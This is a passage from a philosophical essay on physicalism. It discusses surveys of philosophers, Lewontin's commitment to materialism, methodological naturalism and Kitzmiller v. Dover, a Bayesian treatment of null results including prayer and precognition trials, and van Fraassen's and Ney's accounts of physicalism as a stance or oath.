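| Consciousness | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5%, other 29% | 1,020 |

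Physicalism is the most popular view, but with only a bare majority. Fewer than one in four of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and correcting for gender and specialism while also counting people who skipped the question puts physicalism at about 49 per cent. Support hardly changed between 2009 and 2020, going from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent in a comparable group of leading departments.

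Chalmers calls explaining why physical processes come with experience at all the "hard problem". More philosophers think there is such a problem than accept physicalism, so unless the two questions had very different respondents, quite a few physicalists must agree that there is one. They might do so by holding that zombies are conceivable but impossible, which is the most popular answer about zombies and rejects the step from conceivability to possibility. Functionalism, the most popular view of consciousness, holds that a state's causal role makes it a mental state. Few people chose eliminativism, the closest option to illusionism, though some illusionists may have chosen functionalism.

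Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) points out the oddity that about 8 per cent of respondents favoured panpsychism, but only 2 per cent said on another question that particles are conscious. People outside philosophy seem divided too. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), survey participants generally thought of digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

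## Does science assume physical explanation or arrive at it?

Many physicalists who are unpersuaded by the zombie and Mary thought experiments say that science supports their view. Their critics answer that scientists accept only physical explanations, so those are the only ones they have found. In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. If scientists are in that position, their success is not evidence for physicalism.

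### Lewontin's prior commitment

The critics often quote the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. In a January 1997 review of Carl Sagan's book *The Demon-Haunted World* in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that scientists take the side of science against the supernatural because "we have a prior commitment, a commitment to materialism". He argued that scientists start from a commitment to material causes and then build methods and concepts that produce material explanations, and that nothing in the methods of science forces anyone to accept such explanations. He called this materialism absolute, "for we cannot allow a Divine Foot in the door".

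Phillip Johnson, a law professor, led the early campaign for intelligent design, the view that a designer produced some features of living things. He opened *The Unraveling of Scientific Materialism* with Lewontin's review. The Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design, runs Mind Matters (2021), a website that called the passage a "remarkable confession". The Center for Excellence in Preaching offers the passage to preachers as an example of an atheist being candid.

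Lewontin was attacking Sagan's account of why people should trust science. Sagan thought scientists reject fairies and astrology because they follow a method that has consistently produced good explanations without them. Lewontin rejected fairies too, but he disagreed about why scientists do. He complained that scientists make promises they cannot keep, such as a cure for cancer, and that outside their own specialities they have to rely on authority like everyone else. They also accept claims that sound absurd, such as physicists' claim that the pungent cheese he had eaten for lunch was made of tiny, odourless packets of energy with empty space between them. He concluded that something other than the method must explain why scientists tolerate these absurdities but not supernatural ones.

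His reason for the commitment was that an omnipotent god could break the regularities of nature at any moment. But he thought scientists reject some things for a different reason. They leave Martians out of their explanations, he wrote, because the evidence is overwhelming that Mars has none.

Critics have misread one of Lewontin's examples. In the 1930s, geneticists described environmentally caused changes in organisms that faded only after several generations. Later geneticists ignored these observations because they had ruled out the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Mind Matters' *Dogmatic Materialism Is a Damaging Attitude for Science* (2025) presents Lewontin as certain that scientists should reject epigenetics, which includes the study of such changes. But he used the case against Sagan, to show that scientists discard repeatable observations that do not fit their theories.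 Biologists have since returned to the subject, so the commitment delayed this research but did not prevent it.

Lewontin's remark is one scientist's opinion about why his colleagues believe what they do. Even if he was right about their motives, the evidence might still support their conclusion, just as a trial may prove a defendant guilty even if a juror had decided that on the first day.

### Supernatural explanations that scientists tried

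Lewontin's essay includes a case that doesn't fit his account. Newton realised that the planets disturb one another's orbits, and he knew of no force that would restore them, so he supposed that God occasionally corrected them. About a century later, Laplace calculated that the disturbances largely cancel out over time. Newton also credited God with making the planets all orbit the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Laplace explained this by proposing that the Sun and planets had formed from a single rotating cloud.

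*Methodological Naturalism, Analyzed* (Donahue, 2024) lists three more supernatural or non-physical hypotheses that scientists considered and gave up: the vital force in living things, Noah's flood as an explanation of geological deposits, and the separate design of each species. Adam Sedgwick, a clergyman and president of the Geological Society of London, had attributed widespread beds of gravel to the flood. In 1831 he publicly withdrew the idea because the gravels turned out to differ in age.

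These people proposed supernatural causes, and they or their successors dropped them when something else explained the observations better. This is good evidence that scientists arrived at their preference for natural explanations at least partly through experience. In 1934, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said that he assumed no god, angel or devil would interfere with his experiments, and that his success as a scientist had justified the assumption.

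### The argument from methodological naturalism

Stoljar turns this record into an argument for physicalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- It is rational to let the methods of the natural sciences guide what we believe about the nature of the world.
- Those methods in fact lead to a physicalist picture of the world.
- So it is rational to believe physicalism.

Stoljar finds this argument at least as persuasive as the one from causal closure, though philosophers have discussed it less. The first premise is methodological naturalism in the broad sense, which is not specifically about religion. Few people openly reject this premise. Someone might reject the second because nobody can reduce biology or economics to physics, but physicalism does not require such reductions. Some scientists have been vitalists, but this does not undermine the second premise, which is only that physicalism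 is the most likely view at present.

A dualist might also cite the case of Mary and the tomato. Stoljar replies that if Mary's case refutes physicalism, it refutes every view that is compatible with methodological naturalism, so a dualist who accepts the first premise cannot appeal to the case. This reply is hasty because it assumes that scientific methods can produce only the kind of objective description that Mary studied in her room. Stoljar would have to explain why Chalmers's search for laws connecting brain states with experiences is not scientific.

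The second premise also needs more support than the failures of Newton's God and Noah's flood provide. Those failures are evidence against supernatural causes, but a naturalistic dualist like Chalmers can reject such causes too. To reach physicalism, Stoljar needs something else, such as the argument from causal closure or Smart's preference for simpler theories. Stoljar himself warns that intellectual culture is now so physicalist that people accept weaker arguments for physicalism than they would against it.

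Another problem arises if the methods include a rule against non-physical explanations. The second premise would then be true only because scientists had decided in advance to consider only physical explanations.

### A built-in rule or a provisional policy

An American court endorsed a rule of this kind in 2005, in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*. The school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, had wanted ninth-grade biology students to hear a statement that criticised Darwin's theory and referred them to a book on intelligent design, and several parents sued. After a six-week trial, Judge John E. Jones decided that the policy unconstitutionally endorsed religion. He also decided that intelligent design is not science, partly because its supporters appeal to a supernatural cause, and wrote that the restriction to natural explanations is essential to science "by definition and by convention".

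Jones took no position on whether intelligent design was true. He based his decision not only on the rule but also on his findings that supporters of intelligent design wrongly treated any problem for evolution as evidence of a designer, and that biologists had refuted their criticisms of evolution. Still, the philosopher Evan Fales, writing for the website Internet Infidels, thinks the decision helped people who say that science rests on an article of faith, a charge Fales rejects.

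Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman (2010), in *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, distinguish Jones's rule from a provisional policy. Under the rule, scientists can't consider supernatural causes at all, because doing so would not be science. Under the provisional policy, they look for natural causes because natural explanations have succeeded and supernatural ones have failed, and extraordinary evidence could change their minds. Boudry and colleagues compare this policy to the 1775 decision by the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion machines. The Academy had seen so many fail that examining another was a waste of time, even though it had no proof that such a machine was impossible.

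Michael Martin, also at Internet Infidels, points out that an instruction to use only natural explanations is neither true nor false, and that people should judge it by its usefulness. That makes it a policy, like Teller's never wearing brown. But the provisional version depends on a belief about the past, because scientists would have no reason to follow it if supernatural explanations had often succeeded.

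The simplest argument for the built-in rule is that science by definition deals only with what is natural. But definitions of science have a poor record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Science* reports that in the 1930s the chemist Walther Nernst said that science by definition requires an infinite universe, so the Big Bang theory could not be science. The philosopher Elliott Sober has joked that it would not matter whether we called the inquiry "science" or "shmience" if someone had good evidence for a supernatural hypothesis.

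Some philosophers instead define the supernatural as whatever scientists cannot detect. On this definition, if doctors showed that God heals people in answer to prayer, the healing would count as natural. Boudry and colleagues object that a rule against the supernatural would then no longer exclude the designer in intelligent design, because he is supposed to have left detectable traces. Physicalism has the same problem if "physical" means whatever a completed physics includes.

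The philosopher Robert Pennock, who testified for the parents in Dover, argued, like Lewontin, that experiments would be impossible if supernatural beings could suspend the laws of nature. Boudry and colleagues reply by imagining that prayer heals people, but only if the Catholic Church has approved the prayer and a Catholic priest has baptised the patient. Doctors could study these conditions, and chemists could carry on as before. Science would be impossible if a capricious god interfered with everything all the time, but a rule against supernatural explanations would not change that.

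Other defenders of the rule argue that nobody can test a claim about a being who can do anything. This is true of Gosse's God, who put fossils in the rocks to make them look old, but anyone could test the claim that a designer has created 800-pound rabbits in Cleveland by going there to look. Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray that he would believe in design if he saw an angel and was convinced, because others saw it too, that he was not mad.

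Martin thought the most promising argument for the rule was that it keeps people from giving up too soon. A biologist who attributes a puzzling structure to God has no reason to keep looking for its origin. Boudry and colleagues answer that giving up is sometimes sensible, as it was with the search for a perpetual motion machine. In biology, giving up has always turned out to be premature, but we know this from the record of past research, so it supports the provisional policy.

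Donahue defends a position between the two. He points out that when a child knocks a glass off a counter, we can say why he did it and how, by describing his nerves and muscles. If God parted the Red Sea, nobody could say how. Donahue thinks explanations that appeal to God are somewhat unscientific because they lack the detail that scientific ones need. But they could still be true, and people who followed the rule in every inquiry into nature would never find out. If God created the first living cell, for example, they would go on looking for its chemical origin forever. He therefore restricts the rule to areas where natural explanations have already done well.

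The built-in rule has one practical advantage. It lets religious people accept scientific results without worrying that science has ruled out their God. But anyone who adopts it for this reason can no longer appeal to the failure of supernatural hypotheses, because under this rule, as Boudry puts it, God "can never fail as a scientific hypothesis". The provisional policy also better describes what Newton, Sedgwick and Haldane did.

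### From the record to the belief

The philosopher Barbara Forrest, another witness for the parents in Dover, thinks that the record supports metaphysical naturalism. In *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* she accepted that the method does not entail this belief, because to show that nothing exists beyond nature a person would have to know everything. But she argued that it is the only reasonable conclusion from four facts taken together:

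- The method has succeeded.
- People have gained an enormous amount of knowledge by using it.
- Nobody has a comparable method for learning about the supernatural.
- As a result, there is no good evidence that the supernatural exists.

Forrest thought that anyone who claims something exists has to provide evidence for it. She denied the supernatural only tentatively, in the same way that people deny fairies exist.

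Boudry and colleagues are sympathetic to Forrest's conclusion but object to her claim that empirical evidence for the supernatural is "required, but impossible to obtain". If nobody could ever obtain such evidence, we would lack it even if the supernatural existed, so its absence is not evidence either way. Forrest has to give up that claim if she wants to count the lack of evidence in favour of naturalism.

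Robert Larmer, a Canadian philosopher who believes in miracles, makes a similar charge against everyone who argues from the record. He told Mind Matters (2024) that metaphysical naturalists who adopt the rule have "guaranteed that there's nothing that can challenge their hypothesis". In *The Many Inadequate Justifications of Methodological Naturalism* (2019), he argued that neither the definition of science nor its past successes can justify the rule. He would let researchers consider both natural and supernatural causes.

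Larmer's charge is right about the built-in rule but weaker against the provisional policy, because people who were free to propose supernatural causes did so, and the proposals failed. But a provisional policy can become a fixed rule. An editor today would probably reject a biology paper that attributed a protein to God, whatever the evidence. The longer this continues, the weaker the absence of such papers becomes as evidence against supernatural explanations.

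The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in *Methodological Naturalism?* that science is not neutral between religion and naturalism, because people weigh evidence in the light of what they already believe. One of his examples is the economist Herbert Simon's explanation of altruism. Simon assumed that the rational way to behave is to spread one's genes, and asked why people like Mother Teresa do not. He answered that they are docile, meaning that they readily learn what their society teaches. This usually benefits them, he argued, but they are not clever enough to notice which lessons reduce their number of descendants. Plantinga replied that no Christian could accept this explanation. He added that Christians expect people to be altruistic sometimes, and may find cruelty more in need of explanation.

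His other main example was evolution. He argued that a naturalist has to accept it because it is "the only game in town", whereas someone who believes in God can consider other ways living things might have appeared, and so can ask for better evidence. He wanted Christians to do science in their own way, starting from everything they believe they know. Ernan McMullin, a philosopher and Catholic priest, answered in *Plantinga's Defense of Special Creation* that methodological naturalism only determines which studies of nature count as scientific, and doesn't prevent anyone from studying nature in another way.

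Plantinga is right that people with different starting beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from weak evidence. But he underestimated the evidence that living things share ancestors. Fossils, the geographical distribution of species and shared defects in their DNA all support this, and together they are strong enough to convince people who begin with very different beliefs, including Catholics such as Kenneth Miller, the parents' lead expert witness in Dover.

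### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose Rosa wants to know how much this record should affect her confidence. She compares two hypotheses. According to one, only physical causes act in nature. According to the other, non-physical causes are also at work in five fields, such as healing and the growth of embryos. She gives each a probability of 0.5. Then she learns that researchers in all five fields have reported no non-physical cause. If such researchers never raise false alarms, her new confidence that all causes are physical should be:

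P = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*)

Here *q* is the probability that all five fields would have reported nothing even if non-physical causes were at work in them.

If the researchers' method could never report a non-physical cause, *q* is 1 and Rosa's confidence stays at 0.5. This is Larmer's complaint. But if they had a 0.3 probability in each field, independently, of detecting a non-physical cause that was there, *q* is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and her confidence rises to about 0.86. The method can therefore raise her confidence even if it is poor at detecting such causes, as long as it had some chance of doing so in several fields.

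The chances must be independent, though. If Rosa thinks there is a 50% chance that Larmer is right and the whole method is blind, *q* is the average of 1 and 0.17, and her confidence rises only to about 0.63. More fields would not help much, because the same blindness would affect them all.

The formula also supports part of Plantinga's argument, since starting beliefs affect the conclusion. Someone who starts with a confidence of 0.1 in purely physical causes should reach only about 0.40 after five null results, compared with Rosa's 0.86. If there were twenty such fields, that person should reach 0.99, because starting beliefs matter less as independent evidence accumulates.

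Larmer overlooks that a method that can report only physical causes may still fail to find any, so its successes can be evidence that the causes are physical. Suppose researchers have a 0.9 chance of finding a physical explanation that satisfies them in a field where all the causes are physical, and a 0.6 chance where some are not, because they might accept an explanation that is incomplete or mistaken. Each success then favours the view that all the causes are physical by 1.5 to 1. Five successes would raise Rosa's confidence in that view from 0.5 to about 0.88.

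By the same reasoning, Rosa has to count failures as evidence too. Researchers fail with a probability of 0.1 if the causes are all physical and 0.4 if they are not, so one failure favours non-physical causes by four to one. Four successes and one failure would leave her only about 0.56 confident that the causes are all physical. Even if her methods can't detect non-physical causes directly, just as Eddington's scientist can't catch small fish, repeated failures could still be evidence of them.

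The most obvious failure is that nobody can explain why brain activity feels like anything. How much this counts against physicalism depends on how much more likely the failure is if experience is not physical. Brains are extremely complicated and neuroscience is young, so Rosa might put the chance of having no explanation by now at 0.8 if experience is physical and 0.95 if it is not. The failure should then lower a confidence of 0.86 only to about 0.84. Someone who thinks physicalists should have made more progress by now would replace the 0.8 with a smaller number and lower their confidence further.

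### Testing prayer and precognition

Scientists have sometimes tested supernatural or paranormal claims directly. In one of the largest trials of prayer, published in the *American Heart Journal* in 2006, Herbert Benson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,802 coronary bypass patients at six American hospitals to three groups. Members of three Christian organizations prayed for the patients in two of the groups for fourteen days, starting around the time of surgery. They knew each patient only by a first name and an initial, and prayed for a successful operation and a quick recovery without complications. The table shows how many patients had complications within thirty days.

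| What patients were told | Did the groups pray for them? | Patients | Had complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might or might not receive prayers | Yes | 604 | 52% |
| They might or might not receive prayers | No | 597 | 51% |
| They would receive prayers | Yes | 601 | 59% |

Prayer made no detectable difference to patients who did not know whether they were receiving it. Those who knew they were receiving it did slightly worse, perhaps by chance or because knowing made them anxious.

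Boudry and colleagues use this trial to argue against the built-in rule. If science could not deal with the supernatural, the trial would have been pointless. But it could easily have come out differently. If 30 per cent of the patients who received prayers had suffered complications, compared with 51 per cent of the others, the doctors would have had a remarkable result to explain.

In groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce a difference of five percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Friends and relatives probably prayed for many patients in all three groups, and a god might choose not to take part in an experiment. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that strangers' prayers greatly reduce complications, but very weak evidence about whether God exists.

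In 2011 Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, reported nine experiments on whether people can sense the future. In the first, 100 students looked at two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the position at random only after each guess, so the students should have been right half the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 per cent of the time. A score at least that high would happen by luck in about one experiment in a hundred. The nine experiments had more than 1,000 participants, and eight of them gave positive results.

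A leading psychology journal published the paper, so its editors were evidently not following a rule against such claims. Most psychologists still did not believe it. They suspected that Bem's results came from flexible methods of analysis then common in psychology. Their disbelief looks like the prior commitment that Lewontin described, but it had a reasonable basis. After all the past failures to establish precognition, someone might think there is one chance in a million that it exists. A result that luck produces once in a hundred times should not change their mind. Many sceptics also began to doubt ordinary findings obtained in the same way, and several groups repeated Bem's experiments rather than simply dismissing them.

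In 2023, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published the most careful repetition of Bem's first experiment. A panel that included believers and sceptics agreed on the design. The researchers registered their plan publicly before collecting the data, so nobody could change the analysis afterwards to get a better result. Across several laboratories, 2,115 people made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89 per cent of the time. With this many guesses, luck usually shifts the result by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If people could guess correctly 53 per cent of the time, a result below 50 per cent would have been almost impossible.

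A positive result would not necessarily have refuted physicalism, because physicists might have discovered that some physical influence travels backwards in time. Answered prayers would have been harder to reconcile with physicalism, because they would suggest that a mind with no body had changed what happened in a patient's chest. Rosa believes that nothing basic is mental, and she would have had to become much less confident of that.

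### Ghosts and experiences

Ghosts, answered prayers and precognition would all have effects that other people could measure. Doors would slam, patients would recover, or students would guess correctly more often than by chance. Researchers would have some chance of detecting these effects, so repeated failures to find them count against the claims.

Experience is different because nobody needs to detect it. The volunteers in Rosa and Tomas's laboratory know that they are in pain, and they say so. People dispute whether the pain is physical, and the value of the record in that dispute depends on which kind of dualist Rosa is arguing with. Eccles believed that the mind affects nerve cells. Physiologists had some chance of noticing such effects, so their failure to do so counts against him. Epiphenomenalists expect the same recordings as physicalists, so *q* is 1 in Rosa's formula, and no number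 of null results can make her more confident that they are wrong.

Donahue reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks that past success in explaining planets, rocks and species gives us less reason to expect a natural explanation of consciousness, because consciousness is so unlike them. That comparison is a matter of judgement, since living things once seemed just as unlike planets. But the problem with epiphenomenalism remains even if consciousness is like everything else scientists have explained, because epiphenomenalists do not predict that any physical explanation of behaviour will fail.

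Tomas can follow the provisional policy and still say what would make him report a non-physical cause. Suppose volunteers' pain ratings fell whenever a stranger in another city prayed for them, though their doses and brain recordings stayed the same. He would first check the equipment, then ask another laboratory to repeat the experiment. If the effect persisted, he would have to publish it. But he can't describe any brain recording that would settle whether an ordinary pain, one that comes and goes exactly as the physiology predicts, is itself physical.

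## The proposal that physicalism is a stance: van Fraassen, Ney and their critics

Lewontin wrote that scientists commit themselves to materialism before they look at the evidence. About a year earlier, in an essay on materialism and "false consciousness", van Fraassen had argued that materialists share a commitment, but not to any claim about the world. He developed the argument in *The Empirical Stance* (2002), a book based on his Yale lectures.

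The essay begins with the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who thought that physics should be neutral about metaphysics and religion so that people who disagree about those subjects can still do physics together. But some philosophers believe that scientists discover more if they assume that matter is all there is. If those philosophers are right, Duhem gave scientists bad advice. Van Fraassen replies by asking whether this assumption rules anything out.

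### What "matter is all there is" excludes

The claim seems to exclude souls, spirits and cosmic purposes, but to be sure we need to know what would make something non-material. Van Fraassen tried several answers. One was Descartes's view that matter takes up space and minds do not. By that test, the particles that the physicist Heinrich Hertz described, which have mass but no size, would not be material. The philosopher Hartry Field would also have to stop calling himself a materialist, because he thinks that points of space and time, which have no size either, are real.

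Recent materialists often say that everything consists of elementary particles. But when physicists gave up Newton's particles of light for waves in a continuous aether, nobody thought they had refuted materialism. Van Fraassen also mentions a physics article, "Particles do not exist", which argues that the number of particles is relative, much as left and right are. Even if that is correct, he says, materialism is surely not false.

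Materialists remained materialists after physics introduced forces and fields. Anyone who thinks materialism is a thesis must therefore identify one that materialists held both before and after this change. Van Fraassen examined two attempts by philosophers of his time to state such a thesis.

### Place's hypothesis and Smart's definition

Place proposed that sensations are brain processes. Van Fraassen thought this claim, though definite, covered too little to be the whole of materialism. Having a purpose in life is not a sensation, and neither is believing that God has forgiven one's sins. "Matter is all there is" was supposed to settle all such questions at once.

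He also thought that materialists could drop such claims and still be materialists. Suppose neuroscientists found that, even in principle, a person's brain state allows only probabilistic predictions of her decisions. Many materialists would be disappointed, but they would adjust, as they did when physicists came to accept that no quantum state fixes when a radioactive atom will decay.

This example is too easy, because Place's hypothesis does not imply that decisions are predictable, and Papineau's version of causal closure explicitly allows for chance. A harder case would be evidence that people go on feeling pain after all activity in their brains has stopped. Some materialists might look for another physical process to identify with the pain, but many would surely conclude that they had been wrong.

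Smart defined materialism as the theory that there is "nothing in the world over and above" the entities that physicists postulate, including those of future and better physical theories. Van Fraassen objected that Smart had no more idea than anyone else what those future entities would be, and so did not know what he believed. The definition also has an odd consequence if physics never ends and each theory gives way to a better one that implies that the earlier theory's entities do not exist. In that case, nothing that physicists ever postulate exists, so by Smart's definition nothing exists at all. Van Fraassen admitted that Smart would probably have preferred to rephrase the definition.

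Smart saw that his definition let in too much, so he added that materialism is incompatible with "irreducibly emergent laws or properties", for example in biology or psychology. Van Fraassen asked how Smart could know that the definition needed this amendment, since future physics might include such properties. Quantum physics already describes wholes whose properties do not follow from those of their parts. One could conclude that materialism is false, but other materialists would conclude only that Smart had been too attached to classical physics.

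The amendment can also count against van Fraassen. Smart said in advance what would show that he was wrong, as people do when they hold a thesis. His examples came from biology and psychology, so he was probably worried about laws that apply only to living or thinking things, and quantum physics has not introduced any.

### The attitudes that remain

Van Fraassen's main evidence is how easily materialists adjust when their current thesis fails. If materialism were simply belief in that thesis, they would not know what to say next. Yet in the eighteenth century they decided that gravity was material, and in the nineteenth that the electromagnetic field was. They could not have learned this by measurement, because physicists measure a force by the change of motion it produces, and that change is consistent with its cause being a spirit. Newton told a correspondent that he left his readers to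 decide whether the agent behind gravity was material or immaterial.

In his view, materialists knew how to revise their thesis, but did not know that gravity was material. This skill came from attitudes that stayed the same, including strong deference to science about what exists and a readiness to accept that the science of the day is complete, or nearly so. People with these attitudes will call the next thing physicists discover "material" without needing a test for it. The attitudes may include beliefs. Egg (2018), in *Stances and Doctrines in Scientific Metaphysics*, quotes a passage from *The Empirical Stance* in which materialists' deference includes the belief that the scientific description of the world is true, or near enough.

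Van Fraassen attributed "false consciousness" to materialists who think they are defending a theory when they are expressing attitudes. The term comes from Marxist writing, where it means a mistaken understanding of one's own situation or motives. He saw two ways to avoid the mistake. A philosopher might care only about definite views of what exists, without having the materialist attitudes. Or she might have the attitudes and never confuse them with any particular view of the world, though he knew of nobody who had managed this.

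Rosa is like the first of these philosophers, because she has said that a physics that treated tastes and smells as basic would reduce her confidence almost to zero. Tomas has a policy but no doctrine to confuse it with. He is not quite a materialist in van Fraassen's sense, because he looks for physical explanations without deferring to physicists about what exists.

Van Fraassen insisted that he was diagnosing materialism, not refuting it. Each version of materialism makes some claims that evidence can support or undermine, and he expected the tradition to continue after each version had been abandoned. He said that his account gives materialism its due, but few materialists would welcome it, since he also thought their attitudes shade into scientism, the feeling that once scientists have answered their questions there is nothing left to wonder about.

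### Horses on a mountain top

If materialism is a cluster of attitudes, it cannot be an assumption on which scientific theories rest. Van Fraassen imagined a scientist who writes "Matter is all there is; God does not exist" on the first page of his notebook. By the last page he will find that its content has made no difference to his work, and he would have found the same if he had written the opposite.

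Van Fraassen considered the objection that people who believe in special creation would do different biology. In reply, he imagined biologists who accept that horses did not evolve but appeared separately at some time in the past. They would have to ask whether the first horse was a foal or an adult, and what it mated with. They would also have to ask how the species survived inbreeding if there were only a few horses, or what happened to the balance between predators and prey if there were many. Physicists would want to know whether energy was conserved, and where the air went when a horse took its place. If new species always appeared on top of mountains, physicists would have to revise their conservation laws and look for new ones.

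Once biologists and physicists are treating the idea like any other hypothesis, it no longer matters whether it came from a religious text. For this reason van Fraassen denied that any hypothesis can stop science. People who said that a miracle had occurred and investigated no further would have stopped doing science, but that would be their own decision.

The example supports the provisional policy that Boudry and colleagues defended, under which scientists may consider any cause with observable effects. It does not show that scientists' attitudes are unimportant. Van Fraassen accepted that materialist attitudes can shape science, and denied only that the sentence "matter is all there is" does so through its content. Lewontin held a similar view on this point, since he also described materialism as a commitment rather than a discovery.

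### The same problem for empiricism

In *The Empirical Stance*, van Fraassen applied a similar argument to his own position. Empiricists hold, roughly, that people learn about the world only through experience. They are also suspicious of metaphysicians, who explain things by postulating entities that nobody could observe. Philosophers usually assume that holding any philosophical position means believing a particular statement. Van Fraassen called this assumption Principle Zero. If it is true of empiricism, then being an empiricist means believing some statement E+, which might be "Experience is the only source of information about the world."

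Bozzo (2016), in *On What Empiricism Cannot Be*, reconstructs the argument that this leads to a contradiction. Slightly simplified, it runs:

- E+ is a factual claim, and empiricists rule out other claims by showing that they conflict with E+.
- E+ does not conflict with itself, so it is an admissible factual claim.
- As in science, disagreement with any admissible factual claim is also admissible.
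- So the denial of E+ is admissible.
- But the denial of E+ conflicts with E+, so it is not admissible.

Van Fraassen concluded that empiricism is not belief in a statement of this kind, and that Principle Zero is false. A philosophical position can instead be a stance.

Bozzo objects that the argument works only for someone who already assumes that empiricism is a stance. One could resist the argument by distinguishing two senses of "admissible". Geologists accept that evidence can test the claim that the Earth is flat, but they reject the claim as false. An empiricist could treat the denial of E+ the same way. Van Fraassen replies that she would then be one more party to a factual dispute. She could say that metaphysicians are mistaken, but she could not reject their whole enterprise, as he thinks empiricists have always wanted to do.

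Teller thinks the argument supports a weaker conclusion. Nobody can consistently claim that reason requires everyone to accept E+, because by its own standard E+ has no support from experience. But a person could still believe E+, as long as she does not claim it is the only defensible view.

Anja Jauernig has doubted both the argument and the alternative. Bozzo reports her point that E+ conflicts with some metaphysical claims, such as that people can know substantive truths about the world without experience, but apparently not with others, such as that there are universals (properties like redness, considered as things that many objects share). Empiricists were supposed to be able to use E+ against both kinds of claim. Jauernig also argued that empiricists who adopt a stance are at least as badly placed to criticise metaphysics, and that a philosophical position cannot consist in a stance.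 *Empiricism, metaphysics, and voluntarism* (Steup 2011) raises a related worry. If someone asks an empiricist why she dislikes explanations that postulate unobservable things, she will probably say that experience cannot support them, which is close to the doctrine that the stance was meant to replace.

These objections are serious for van Fraassen's empiricism but less so for his account of materialism. Egg points out that "matter is all there is" does not seem to refute itself as E+ does. The thesis is instead either empty or likely to turn out false as science changes. This argument depends on the history of physics and on Hempel's dilemma, so it would be unaffected if the argument about E+ failed.

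### What holds a stance together

Van Fraassen's critics complained that he had said very little about what a stance is. In his reply, *Ladyman, Lipton, and Teller on The Empirical Stance*, he went back to the ordinary uses of the word. A stance can be a ledge on which a climber secures a rope, or the way an athlete positions her body before a difficult move, and each puts someone in a position to do something. A philosophical stance affects which approaches a person finds promising, which comparisons she finds apt, and which explanations she finds unsatisfying. He agreed with Teller that a stance resembles a policy, and added that two people who share a policy can still make different decisions, because it does not settle every case.

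Van Fraassen also tried to explain why a stance is more than a list of unrelated attitudes. Suppose Peter intends to become a hippopotamus and believes that he cannot succeed. We can report both facts without contradicting ourselves, but Peter's intention conflicts with his belief, because intending to do something requires thinking that success is at least possible. Van Fraassen thought that the beliefs, values and intentions in a stance are all connected in this way. A stance also includes a commitment to keep it, since it would be strange to say "I am committed to this, but not to staying committed."

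The same ties limit how far a physicalist can replace belief with an attitude. Someone who defers to physicists about what exists, but thinks that physicists are no better than astrologers at finding out, is in Peter's position. Van Fraassen similarly says of empiricism that the slogan that experience is our only source of information "comes along" with a commitment to empirical inquiry, even though the commitment is not based on the slogan. A materialist stance would likewise bring with it the belief that physics is a good guide to what exists.

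### Ney's oath

Van Fraassen described materialists without being one himself. Ney (2008), a physicalist, defended a similar account in *Physicalism as an attitude*. On her view, physicalism is an attitude or an oath. Physicalists undertake to decide what exists solely by what current physics posits.

Ney's oath is a little like a promise to obey the law. Someone who made that promise in 1990 is still bound by the same promise, even though parliament has since passed many new laws that change what she has to do. Similarly, a person who took Ney's oath in 1995 would have said then that neutrinos have no mass, and a few years later that they have some, without giving up physicalism.

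Ney argued that treating physicalism as an oath avoids both horns of Hempel's dilemma. An oath to follow current physics cannot turn out false, because it is neither true nor false. It also has clear content, because anyone can find out what it requires by asking a physicist. In *Two Physicalisms*, Ney adds that a physicalism defined by an unknown future theory gives researchers no guidance.

*Two Physicalisms* also quotes Hempel's suggestion that mechanism in biology, the view that living things are physical and chemical systems, is perhaps best understood as a "heuristic maxim". Under this maxim, biologists should keep looking for physical and chemical theories of life. The maxim had been very successful, and vitalists had nothing to match it. So Hempel, who had raised a problem for physicalism as a thesis, saw value in something like it as a rule. But his maxim is closer to Tomas's policy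 than to Ney's oath, because it guides what kind of explanation people look for rather than prescribing what they believe in, as the oath does.

In later work, Ney explains that physicalists let physics decide only what exists *fundamentally*, and that they can learn about everything else in other ways. The oath therefore doesn't rule out things like spaghetti, which no physical theory mentions.

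A harder problem is that physicists do not think they have finished. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar says that current physics is incomplete, so it is not reasonable to base one's whole view of what exists on it. The comparison with the law fails here. People can obey today's laws while expecting parliament to change them, because obeying a law does not mean believing that it is perfect. But nobody can coherently believe that today's list of basic things is complete while expecting physicists to add to it, as they almost certainly will when they find out what dark matter is. The person who takes the oath would do better to use the current list without believing that it is complete. That is a sensible policy, but it commits her only to leaving souls out for now, not to saying that there are none.

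### Democritus and the year 3000

Stoljar also argues that a person can be a physicalist without having Ney's attitude, and can have the attitude without being a physicalist. His example of the first is Democritus. Philosophers usually count both Democritus and the Roman poet Lucretius, who also believed in atoms, as physicalists. But neither could have sworn to follow physics, because there were no physicists in their time.

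A defender of the oath might say that "physics" here means a type of theory, which could exist before anyone worked as a physicist. Stoljar replies that resolving to be guided by the truth of a particular theory is hard to distinguish from believing it, which would make physicalism a thesis again. He adds that we would still face Hempel's question, because we have to ask which theory the person is resolving to follow.

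Ney could accept that Democritus was a materialist but not a physicalist in her sense. However, her account would then not explain what Democritus, Hobbes and Smart seem to have agreed about, since that cannot be an attitude to physicists.

Stoljar's other example comes from Ney, who imagines that by the year 3000 physicists have had to accept irreducible minds. Stoljar thinks it would be wrong to describe people who still kept the oath as physicalists.

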